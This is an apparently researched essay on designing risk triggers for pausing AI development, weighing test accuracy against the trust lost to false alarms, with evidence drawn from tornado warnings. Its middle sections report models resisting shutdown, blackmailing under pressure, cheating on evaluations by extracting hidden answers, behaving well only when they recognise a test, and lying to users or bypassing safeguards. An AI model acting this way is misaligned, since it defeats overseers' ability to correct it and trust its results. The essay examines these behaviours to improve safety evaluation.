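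One version adds safety tests. The system's initial risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, and the chance of failing each test equals the risk at that moment. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures, which a fixed delay does not allow. Even a crude test like this one, which often cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, is therefore useful.

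### How likely is the hard world?

The largest set of estimates comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. The main question was how likely progress in AI is to one day lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The quoted wording is from the 2023 survey, as given in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the same question in the latest survey and gives the results.

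*Will AI kill us all* (2026) also collects personal estimates from Evan Hubinger (Anthropic's head of alignment), Geoffrey Irving (formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and Marcus Williams (OpenAI). SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* adds one from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who calls his own estimate absurdly high.

| Who | Outcome | Period and conditions | Estimate |
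|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | The same | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Next ten years | Above 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | None stated | About 50% |
| Williams (as reported) | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
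| Nanda | Extinction | None stated | At least 10% |

None of these is an estimate of *P*. Developers in a hard world might notice the problem in time to prevent a catastrophe. If they do so in half of hard worlds, a 10% chance of catastrophe from misalignment implies a 20% chance that the world is hard. But the survey question did not mention misalignment, so respondents could have included catastrophes that people cause with an obedient system, which could happen in an easy world.

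The answers may also reflect expected precautions. A researcher who expects governments to impose strict triggers has reason to give a low probability of catastrophe, so using that answer to argue against strict triggers would be a mistake. Williams's estimate doesn't have this problem because it assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Estimates also depend on who answers. According to Portfolio, only about 10% of those AI Impacts invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The personal estimates come from people willing to speak publicly, who may be unusually worried. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a version of the survey question was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports a poll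 of 50 Nordic researchers and experts on the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others thought it was low, and still others said nobody knows enough to give a number.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the way AI Impacts frames its question. Wording does affect other answers in the survey. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts have no track record of predicting such advanced AI, so nobody can check how reliable their probabilities are.

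The estimates can still show which disagreements would change the trigger. The December 2024 answers can serve as rough values of *P*. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss 200, the 51% of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more should prefer the sensitive trigger. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the lower quartile was 1%, so at least a quarter of respondents should prefer the insensitive one. If a false alarm costs 5 instead, the break-even risk is 28%. Only 26% of respondents put the risk at 25% or more, so a minority would choose the sensitive trigger.

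At a cost of 2, the break-even of 11% lies between the median answer and the mean. Expected cost rises in proportion to *P*, so a rule-maker who trusts every respondent equally should use the mean of 18% and choose the sensitive trigger. Very high answers, some as high as 100%, pull the mean well above the median, so the choice depends on how much weight the most worried researchers deserve.

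## How far AI tests can tell danger from safety

Developers will have to write their triggers before anyone knows how likely the hard world is. They have more control over the test, and only a better test can reduce both false alarms and missed warnings at once.

In the earlier example of a test for hidden aims, the average scores of dangerous and harmless models were two standard deviations apart. The table shows the share of harmless models that this test, a worse one and a better one would each stop if the developer required each to catch 90% or 99% of the dangerous models.

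| Gap between average scores | False-alarm rate at a 90% hit rate | False-alarm rate at a 99% hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 91% |
| 2 | 24% | 63% |
| 3 | 4% | 25% |

The original test stops 24% of harmless models when it is set to catch 90% of dangerous ones, and 63% when it is set to catch 99%. The better test catches 99% of dangerous models while stopping only about 24% of harmless ones.

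Published results often leave out the information needed to judge how well a test separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, and they usually report how often they succeed. Kaur points out that this success rate means little unless readers also know how often the same methods succeed against an acceptable model. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failure is then nine times as probable with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure is only 1.5 times as probable with an acceptable model, and five independent failures are weaker evidence that a model is acceptable than one failure of the first campaign.

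### How many clean results are enough

Kaur's preprint works out how much a clean result on a benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts, can prove. It compares a dangerous model, which gives a harmful answer to a share *w* of prompts, with an acceptable model that does so half as often. If all *n* answers are harmless, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − *w*)/(1 − *w*/2)]<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ e<sup>−*nw*/2</sup>

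The acceptable model is slightly more likely to give a harmless answer, so the ratio starts at 1 and shrinks with each one. After 520 harmless answers, one for each prompt in the widely used AdvBench set, the ratio is 0.07 if the harm rate *w* is 1% and 0.77 if it is 0.1%. A developer that started with a 5% probability of danger would lower it to about 0.4% if the harm rate is 1%, but only to 3.9% if it is 0.1%.

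The release rule given earlier requires a developer that starts from even odds with a loss ratio of 100 to get a clean result with a likelihood ratio of 1/100 or less. Solving for *n* gives about 9.2/*w* trials. The table shows Kaur's exact figures, the same calculation for the 5% starting probability, and the chance that a dangerous model would pass AdvBench without giving a single harmful answer.

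| Harm rate of the dangerous model | Trials needed from even odds | Trials needed from a 5% probability | Chance of passing 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 915 | about 330 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | about 3,320 | 59% |
| 0.01% | 92,097 | about 33,200 | 95% |

The number of trials needed depends much more on how rare the harmful behaviour is than on how bad a miss would be. Starting from even odds, the number rises by half if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm rather than 100 times, and tenfold if the harmful behaviour is a tenth as common.

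Kaur uses the term *evidential ceiling* for the most that one result can shift belief within a given budget. If a developer can run at most 100,000 trials, a clean result cannot halve the odds of danger when the harm rate is below about 0.0014%. The eight public test sets in the preprint have at most 2,100 prompts each. They can provide good evidence about common harms, but a developer needs another kind of evidence for rare and catastrophic ones.

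A trigger that fires on a single harmful answer can also be a mistake. Over 520 prompts, a dangerous model with a harm rate of 1% should give about five harmful answers, and an acceptable model with half that rate should give two or three. Exactly one harmful answer is nearly seven times as probable from the acceptable model, so it is evidence of safety. It would be evidence of danger if the dangerous model's rate were below about 0.27% and the acceptable model's were still half that. If testers only want to know whether a model can produce a dangerous output at all, one example they can reproduce nearly settles the question.

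### Where the calculation fails

These sample sizes assume that the trials are independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between answers within it. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the 92,097 trials required in the table rise to roughly 313,000. Similarly, an expert who tries a hundred approaches, each building on the last, has run one trial. A second trial would have to start again with nothing carried over.

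The calculation also assumes a fixed scoring rule. Changing the rule to count borderline answers as harmful raises the measured harm rate, and a smaller sample may then be enough if dangerous models give more borderline answers than acceptable models do. If both kinds of model give them equally often, the change only adds false alarms.

Defining an acceptable model as one that does harm half as often as a dangerous one is a modest standard. If an acceptable model did harm a tenth as often, the required sample would fall by a little under half. If it did harm only 10% less often, the sample would have to be five times as large as under the original definition.

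Finally, the test has to resemble real use. Kaur found that prompts in two public benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. Some difference is expected, because these benchmarks imitate attackers rather than ordinary users. But a clean result on one kind of prompt doesn't limit how often a model could cause harm on another.

If a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well for that reason, all its answers depend on that recognition, and further prompts add almost nothing. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of recognising the test and behaving well throughout. The likelihood ratio of a clean result can never fall below 0.2, however many prompts the developer uses. With a 5% starting probability of danger and a loss ratio of 100, the developer needs a ratio of 0.19 or less to carry on, so no clean result would be enough.

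### Dangers that arrive between tests

A developer also has to notice a dangerous capability as successive models approach it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how well a testing programme does this. They place dangers on a scale from 0 to 10 and set the trigger at level 5. Tests at each level have some sensitivity, and the developer's estimate of the danger is the highest level at which any test detects something. The chance of missing the crossing altogether is

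e<sup>−*S*</sup>

where *S* is the total sensitivity of the tests between the trigger and the highest level the models reach.

A modest testing programme that covers all levels evenly does fairly well, with just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing entirely. If its tests become much weaker above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the money to design harder ones, that chance rises to 40%. If the developer moves the trigger up into the poorly tested range, the chance exceeds 80%, even for a programme that tests the lower levels thoroughly. A developer therefore can't safely raise its trigger without also building tests for the new level.

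A developer that instead puts all its effort into tests beyond the trigger will badly underestimate the danger as it grows, and will have little time to prepare when an alarm comes. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests close to what current models can do and tests for more severe dangers. They also show how competition can undermine a programme that starts well. Early investment makes the estimates accurate for a while, which reassures everyone, but companies then stop paying for new tests, and the old ones can no longer measure what the models can do.

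These percentages come from settings chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured the sensitivity of real tests in this way. The model also excludes false alarms, so it can show how more testing reduces misses but not how many unnecessary pauses the extra tests would cause.

A test aimed at the right level can still miss the danger if the testers don't try hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. A model may need better tools, more computing time or several attempts before it shows what it can do. Bova and colleagues mention that METR expected its results for OpenAI's o1 model to be too low because METR had little time to improve the software through which the model worked. Testers can check their methods on a reference model that is known to have the capability. If the methods fail to reveal the capability in that model, failing to find it in the new model is only weak evidence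 that it is absent. Kaur observes that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never publish how their tests perform on them. The check also overstates the test's hit rate if the reference model behaves normally under test and the new one does not.

### Alarming results with ordinary explanations

Tests for hidden aims can also make a harmless model look dangerous. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI testing body, the AI Security Institute, critiques research on *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. It compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Those researchers collected impressive anecdotes until one of them, Herb Terrace, recorded every exchange with his chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been unconsciously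 prompting the right signs.

In a famous anecdote from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep machines out. Summerfield and colleagues note that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Without the full transcript, nobody can tell how much of the deception was the model's own idea.

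Other results come from experiments with weak controls. In a study of deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers, and the models gave more of them, as any model that follows instructions would. In a study of blackmail, researchers put the model under strong pressure in a scenario that closed off other ways of reaching its goal. The study showed that the model could produce blackmail, but provided little evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary work.

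A contrived scenario is a poor basis for a trigger if it makes harmless models misbehave almost as often as dangerous ones. If 90% of dangerous models and 85% of harmless ones misbehave in it, misbehaviour raises the probability that a model is dangerous from, say, 5% to only about 5.3%, even when the transcript is shocking.

Research on shutdown shows how a better control can change the interpretation of a test result. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, some of which disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined one of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a setting where researchers had earlier reported such resistance. The model was trying to complete what it took to be its main task, and it stopped resisting once the prompt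 made clear that shutdown took priority. A risk trigger based on the original prompt would have fired because an instruction was badly worded.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 67% of trials after one clarification of the prompt, and still did so in 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction. It also argues that most results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. A trigger should use the version of the test with the clearest instruction, because a harmless model is least likely to fail that version.

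Summerfield and colleagues do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely, and they praise some of the research for its openness and controls. Their demand for controls is strongest where researchers claim to know how often a model misbehaves, and weaker where a developer claims that its model never does something, since one well-documented case refutes that claim. They also object to words such as "pretending" and "understand", but this matters less for a trigger, which can be defined by a model's actions however researchers describe them.

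Later work is meant to fill the gaps the critique identified. *SchemeArena* (2026) gives AI agents harmless short-term tasks and varies how strongly the surrounding material hints at scheming. This separates agents that scheme of their own accord from those that can scheme when told to. Earlier tests had a few dozen scenarios at most and could not reliably make this distinction.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) accept many of the same criticisms and look for evidence outside the laboratory. They searched more than 183,420 transcripts that people had shared on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026, and found 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. None of the incidents was catastrophic, but in some cases models lied to users or got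 around safeguards.

This is good evidence that such behaviour happens outside contrived experiments. It is weaker evidence of how common the behaviour is, because people post striking conversations and nobody knows how many uneventful ones they leave out. The increase may partly reflect wider use of AI agents, which have more opportunities to do damage. A trigger based on the number of incidents could fire because a product had become popular, so it should use incidents per task if the developer can measure them.

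### One model, three measurements

Even a careful measurement can fall on either side of a trigger. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and estimated its *time horizon*. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The model often cheated, so the estimate depends on how the testers score those attempts. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others it exploited its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

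| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tests can measure reliably |

If a developer had promised to pause at a time horizon of 48 hours, METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, would not set off the trigger. Even the top of the confidence interval is below 48 hours. Either of the other rules would set it off. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest estimate roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the highest at nearly seven working weeks.

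Counting cheating as failure is reasonable if the trigger concerns honest work on software. It is less reasonable if the danger is that a model will get round restrictions, because finding a hidden answer requires some of the same skill. The developer should therefore set both the scoring rule and the cut-off before the test.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI progress. This was a sensible use of the available evidence, although OpenAI had supplied the benchmark scores. A rule based only on the time horizon would have given no clear answer.

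METR found it partly reassuring that the model cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. Fewer bad signs probably mean that training has worked if we are in an easy world, but in a hard world they may mean that the test has stopped working. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports a separate assessment, which found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the older models used for comparison. This is useful, but it offers limited reassurance if the older models are hard to judge.

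### Combining weak indicators

When no single test separates dangerous models from harmless ones well, a developer can combine several. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts list *indicators*, the kinds of behaviour that would suggest a loss of control, and then look for *indications*, documented cases of that behaviour. The institute proposes seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour.

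The indications determine a warning level from 0 to 5. At level 1, they come only from research. At level 2, there are isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings point to the same indicator. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across real uses. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, strategic concealment, measurable harm, and three or more indicators in a single case. At level 5, control has broken down and corrections no longer work. The levels give analysts a common vocabulary, but they have no probabilities attached, so a developer would still have to decide which level meets its threshold for action.

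If indicators are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose one model in 1,000 is dangerous, the loss ratio is 100, and a developer observes three indicators, each three times as probable from a dangerous model. Together they are 27 times as probable from a dangerous model, which raises the probability of danger from 0.1% to 2.6%, well above the action threshold of about 1%. If all three come from the same event, such as one confusing instruction, the combined ratio may be only 3, which would put the probability at 0.3%, and the developer should carry on.

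The institute's indicators overlap in this way. A model that blackmails an engineer to avoid being replaced could count as scheming, manipulation and self-preservation at once. Three indicators in a single case may therefore be better evidence of how serious the case is than of how likely the model is to be dangerous.

Suppose a trigger averages the scores of seven indicators, each as accurate as the worst test in the first table, which had a false-alarm rate of 61% at a 90% hit rate. At the same hit rate, the trigger's false-alarm rate would be about 9% if the indicators were independent. If the indicators' scores correlated at 0.5 among models of the same kind, the rate would be 48%, and adding more such indicators could not bring it below about 45%.

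*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes handling this with Bayesian networks, diagrams that link causes to their effects and attach a probability to each link. If two test results share a cause, the network can avoid counting them as independent evidence. Somebody still has to estimate the probabilities, and there are few confirmed cases of hidden aims to base them on. The developer can make this easier by using kinds of evidence that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, such as a behavioural test, records of real use, and an examination of the model's internal workings. One badly worded prompt could distort the results of seven behavioural tests at once, but it would not affect all three kinds of evidence.

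## What is known about cry-wolf effects

Even a good test for a rare danger produces mostly false alarms. The calculations so far are based on the assumption that people respond to the tenth alarm as readily as to the first, but they may not. The *cry-wolf effect* is a weaker response to a warning because earlier warnings proved false. If the effect is strong, the false alarms from a sensitive trigger make people much less likely to respond when the danger is real.

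The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz put forward the modern version of the hypothesis in *Cry Wolf* (1984), which holds that a warning system works only if people believe it and that each false alarm weakens their belief. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes his laboratory experiments, in which he threatened people with painful shocks and then cancelled them. Each cancellation made people trust the warnings less. But people in a laboratory have little besides earlier warnings to judge a new one by, whereas people at home can look at the sky or ask a neighbour. Most of the evidence from outside the laboratory concerns tornado warnings in the United States, about three quarters of which are false alarms.

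### Deaths, shelter and surveys

The strongest evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009). Simmons and Sutter ran a regression on American tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004, comparing areas with different false-alarm ratios while controlling for other factors, such as tornado strength. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher. The result held for several ways of drawing the areas and choosing the years.

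They also found that false alarms and the length of advance warning affected casualties about equally. This suggested that the National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms. If that is right, its warning threshold was already close to the best one for its forecasting skill.

Surveys can measure whether people took shelter, which casualty figures do not. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, usually within a month, and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. The researchers estimate that a ratio 10 percentage points higher lowers the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and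 the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%. In a county where 80% of people would take some protective action, a ratio 25 points higher would reduce that share to about 71%. The researchers urge caution about the result, and only 11% of the households they tried to survey took part.

For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto ran four surveys in 2016 with 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, where tornadoes kill the most people. An average of about 88% of tornado warnings in the respondents' counties over the previous five years had been false. Neither this false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. Lim and colleagues conclude that fears of a complacent public may be overblown, and that a forecaster who is undecided about a tornado warning should issue it.

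Chance alone does not easily explain the difference between the two surveys. Based on their standard errors, the earlier survey suggests that a ratio 10 points higher lowers the odds of acting by 6% to 29%, while the later one suggests that any reduction is at most about 6%.

In a large regional survey reported in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people who trusted the agency less were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. False alarms and missed tornadoes both count as inaccuracy, so a forecaster cannot protect the agency's reputation just by issuing fewer warnings.

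### An experiment with random assignment

Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, assigned people at random to good or bad forecasts, whereas surveys compare people who live in different places. Participants from the UK general population played ten rounds of an online game, each representing a season. They began each season with 500 points and saw a forecast of how likely extreme weather was, with a warning if the probability was 60% or more. They then stated how much they would pay for protection, which would prevent all losses in an extreme season but was wasted in a normal one. Their decisions affected their real earnings.

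For the first nine seasons, one group received accurate forecasts, one received forecasts prone to false alarms, and one received forecasts prone to misses. By design, about 28% of warnings would be false in the accurate group and about 57% in the false-alarm group. In the tenth season everyone received accurate forecasts, so any difference in behaviour came from people's earlier experience.

Participants who had experienced more false alarms offered less for protection when they received a warning. This is a cry-wolf effect, and random assignment makes it hard to attribute to other causes. It was small compared with the effect of the forecast probability. Even after a run of bad forecasts, participants still paid more when that probability was higher.

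People who had experienced more misses offered more for protection when there was no warning, as might be expected, but they also offered more when there was one. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues therefore found no sign that misses made people ignore warnings, although in the survey by Ripberger and colleagues a reputation for either false alarms or misses was associated with lower trust. Participants in the experiment risked points in a game rather than their homes, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it would be in an emergency.

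### Why the results differ

One reason is that people have little idea how often warnings are false. Respondents to the 2016 surveys estimated on average that 39% of warnings were false alarms, less than half the true figure, and their guesses barely correlated with their own county's record. In the telephone survey, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although most of the areas had false alarm ratios above 50%. Studies of perceived false alarms therefore measure something different from studies of actual ones.

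In the 2016 surveys, people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, which is the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. The odds of acting rose by about 1% for each percentage point increase in the perceived false-alarm ratio. Lim and colleagues call this puzzling. One possible explanation is that people who shelter at every warning remember more false alarms because they have made more unnecessary trips.

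The telephone survey suggests that people don't notice the false alarm ratio, which makes it harder to see how the ratio could change what they do. They might pick up habits from neighbours and local officials without knowing the ratio itself. Or the ratio might reflect other differences between counties. Counties that are difficult to forecast for could also have weaker storms or fewer shelters, and their residents may differ in income or in how they feel about risk. Simmons and Sutter could allow for some of these differences, but neither they nor the survey researchers could allow for all of them.

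The studies also measure different outcomes. Deaths depend on what people do in the most violent storms and whether they have anywhere safe to go. People asked about a hypothetical warning don't have to act on their answers. A memory of a real warning is better evidence, but the 2016 respondents were recalling tornadoes from any time in the past, while the telephone survey asked about one recent event.

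Reviewers even disagree about what individual experiments show. Lim and colleagues cite LeClerc and Joslyn's 2015 study of winter weather decisions as evidence against a false-alarm effect, while Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite it as evidence for one. We would expect such disagreement if the effect were real but modest, which seems the best reading of the evidence as a whole. None of these studies found that people stopped responding to warnings altogether, as the villagers do in the fable.

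### False alarms that people understand

A false alarm may damage trust less if people can see the reason for it. Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to say in their own words what a false alarm was. About 41% described a warning that had a real basis but did not come true, such as one for a funnel cloud that never touched the ground. Another 35% described a warning given without good cause, and a few of them said that forecasters had lied. Both cases officially count as the same error, but many people evidently distinguish between them.

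It is less certain whether the distinction changes behaviour. People who gave the first definition tended to think false alarms were rarer, and those who gave the second tended to think they were more common, but both correlations were weak. The second reversed once the analysis controlled for other factors, and neither definition predicted who took action. The weather service had no routine way of telling the public that a warning had been false, or why, so the survey could not test the effect of a good explanation. Breznitz's 1984 book has a chapter on attempts to restore credibility by explaining the causes of false alarms.

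People don't necessarily resent a false alarm. Respondents in 2016 reported much more relief and gratitude after a tornado did not appear than they had during the warning, but no more anger. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, although 38% said they would second-guess it. When people explained why they had not acted in the past, 1,341 said they had not believed the storm was a threat, and only 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate.

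Carnation, Washington, which lies below a dam, had a very different experience. In July 2020, a crew working on the warning system accidentally set off a siren and a recorded voice telling residents that the dam had failed. Nautilus reports that this was the first of eight false alarms in four years. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and waited for people who didn't come. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she knew that waiting was probably the wrong decision. No danger had justified any of these alarms, and evacuating a town is much more disruptive than spending a few minutes in a cellar.

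False alarms probably do the least harm when people can see that the danger was real and responding was not much of a burden. It also helps if they already trust whoever gives the warning. In the telephone survey, people with more trust in their local weather providers thought false alarms were rarer, regardless of their county's actual record. A recent miss may also help by reminding people what the warnings are for. Repeated equipment failures that force people into a burdensome response meet none of these conditions.

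### Compliance in the two-world example

*Compliance* is the probability that the people who must respond to an alarm do so. The earlier comparison of a sensitive and an insensitive trigger assumed 100% compliance for both.

Suppose the insensitive trigger keeps full compliance but false alarms reduce the sensitive trigger's compliance to *k*. An alarm that nobody obeys is as bad as a miss, so the sensitive trigger now averts the danger with probability 0.9*k* instead of 0.9. With 5 false alarms at a cost of 1 each, and a miss costing 200, its expected cost in the hard world is

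5 + 200(1 − 0.9*k*) = 205 − 180*k*

The insensitive trigger costs 100.5, so the sensitive one loses its advantage when *k* falls below 104.5/180, or about 58%. This assumes that every false alarm incurs its full cost, even when people ignore it. If ignored alarms cost nothing, the threshold is 57%.

If compliance is below 58%, the sensitive trigger is worse even for someone who is certain that alignment is hard. The less likely someone thinks that is, the more compliance the trigger needs to be the better choice. With full compliance, it is better if the hard world is at least 5.6% likely. That break-even probability rises to about 10% at 80% compliance, 17% at 70%, and 56% at 60%. A developer that gives the hard world a 10% chance should therefore prefer the sensitive trigger only if compliance is at least 81%.

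Assuming full compliance with the insensitive trigger is generous, because misses can damage trust and some people ignore every alarm. If its compliance is 80%, the sensitive trigger needs only about 47% compliance to do better in the hard world. The tornado estimates give a rough idea of whether it would reach that level. About half of the insensitive trigger's alarms are false in the hard world, compared with 85% of the sensitive trigger's. For a gap of that size, the telephone survey's estimate for any protective action implies that compliance would fall from 80% to about 67%, which is still enough for the sensitive trigger to do better. The survey's estimate for sheltering implies a fall to about 42%, which is not enough. The 2016 surveys found no effect, which implies that compliance would stay at 80% and the sensitive trigger would do much better.

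The two triggers correspond closely to two cut-offs on the earlier test for hidden aims, if the developer tests about 21 harmless models. The developer could also choose other cut-offs, which give other combinations of hits and false alarms. The table shows the expected cost of five cut-offs in the hard world, assuming compliance starts at 100% and drops by a fixed number of percentage points for each false alarm expected over the period.

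| Hit rate | Expected false alarms | Cost with no loss of compliance | Cost if each false alarm takes 5 points | Cost if each false alarm takes 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 100 | 103 | 105 |
| 70% | 1.5 | 61 | 72 | 82 |
| 80% | 2.6 | 43 | 63 | 84 |
| 90% | 5.0 | 25 | 70 | 114 |
| 98% | 11.0 | 15 | 122 | 211 |

If people always comply with warnings, the most sensitive of these triggers is best. If each false alarm takes 5 points off compliance, the best hit rate is a little above 80%, and if each takes 10 points, it is about 75%. In both of these cases the best threshold lies between the extremes, because a more sensitive trigger detects more dangers but makes people less likely to act on its warnings.

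Changing the threshold also cannot fully make up for lost trust. If each false alarm reduces compliance by 10 points, the best trigger has a cost of about 81, more than five times that of the best trigger with full compliance. Keeping people willing to respond is therefore worth far more than fine-tuning the threshold.

### From tornadoes to AI

These figures depend on how much each false alarm reduces compliance, which nobody has measured for AI. The tornado studies are a poor substitute, partly because each household decides for itself whether to respond to a warning. If compliance falls from 80% to 70%, one more household in ten fails to take shelter, and the rest are as safe as before. A pause in AI training depends on a few executives or officials. Compliance is then the chance that they decide to pause, and if they don't, nobody is protected.

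Having few responders helps because they can read the evidence themselves and may have helped to write the rule. After a false alarm, a developer can show them the odd behaviour that set off the trigger and explain what caused it, which a weather service can hardly do for every household in a county. A small group that understands a near miss might lose very little trust. But its members also bear much of the burden of a pause, and a month without training is a far greater sacrifice than any covered in the tornado studies. They may also have the power to rewrite the rule, so a cry-wolf effect inside a company could lead them to raise the threshold rather than ignore an alarm.

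AI alarms should also be much rarer. Counties in the 2016 surveys averaged about 13 tornado warnings each in five years, enough for residents to form habits. A developer might pause once or twice in that time, and its first false alarm could shape opinion for years. Jungkyu Rhys Lim, the surveys' lead author, told Nautilus that responses to tornado warnings in a region used to them may not be a good guide to responses to an unprecedented dam failure. He thought Carnation's case was closer to the false missile alert sent to phones across Hawaii in January 2018, which the authorities took 38 minutes to correct. In a later survey, one person said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be more ready to take precautions next time. Such cases suggest that responses to a rare and frightening false alarm are hard to predict, and that an average from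 frequent warnings won't help much.

Tornado warnings also come with quick feedback, since people know by the next morning whether there was a tornado. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested the effect of feedback by giving 80 students a quality-control task and an automated alarm that was either better or worse at it than they were. Students with the better alarm used it too little. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased both their trust in the alarm and their use of it, but feedback did not stop students with the worse alarm from relying on it. After an AI alarm, the developer may never learn whether the danger was real, so people have no easy way to learn that a good trigger deserves their trust. False alarms are also harder to prove false, which may slow the loss of trust,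 but only if people are willing to wait for the evidence.

AI risk is politically contested, so many people will not wait for evidence before judging whether an alarm was false. Companies, investors and governments have a great deal at stake in whether AI is dangerous, whereas few people gain or lose from whether a county takes tornado warnings seriously. When nothing visible follows an AI alarm, people who distrust those who raised it can call it false, while people who trust them can call it a near miss. Compliance may then depend less on the trigger's record than on who is describing it.

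## What early AI alarms have done to political trust

False alarms can change the people who give warnings as well as the people who hear them. An official ridiculed for one alarm may, without saying so, demand stronger evidence before giving the next. The World Health Organization (WHO) is a well-documented example. Critics accused it of overreacting to influenza in 2009 and of reacting far too slowly to Ebola in 2014.

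### The influenza alarm of 2009

WHO can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" under rules that bind 194 countries. It first did so on 25 April 2009, after a new strain of H1N1 influenza (swine flu) appeared in Mexico. In June it moved to phase 6, its highest pandemic level. The pandemic was much milder than many experts had feared. According to *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization’s International Health Regulations (2005)*, the April declaration drew considerable criticism for causing unnecessary fear, and several member countries did not follow WHO's recommendations.

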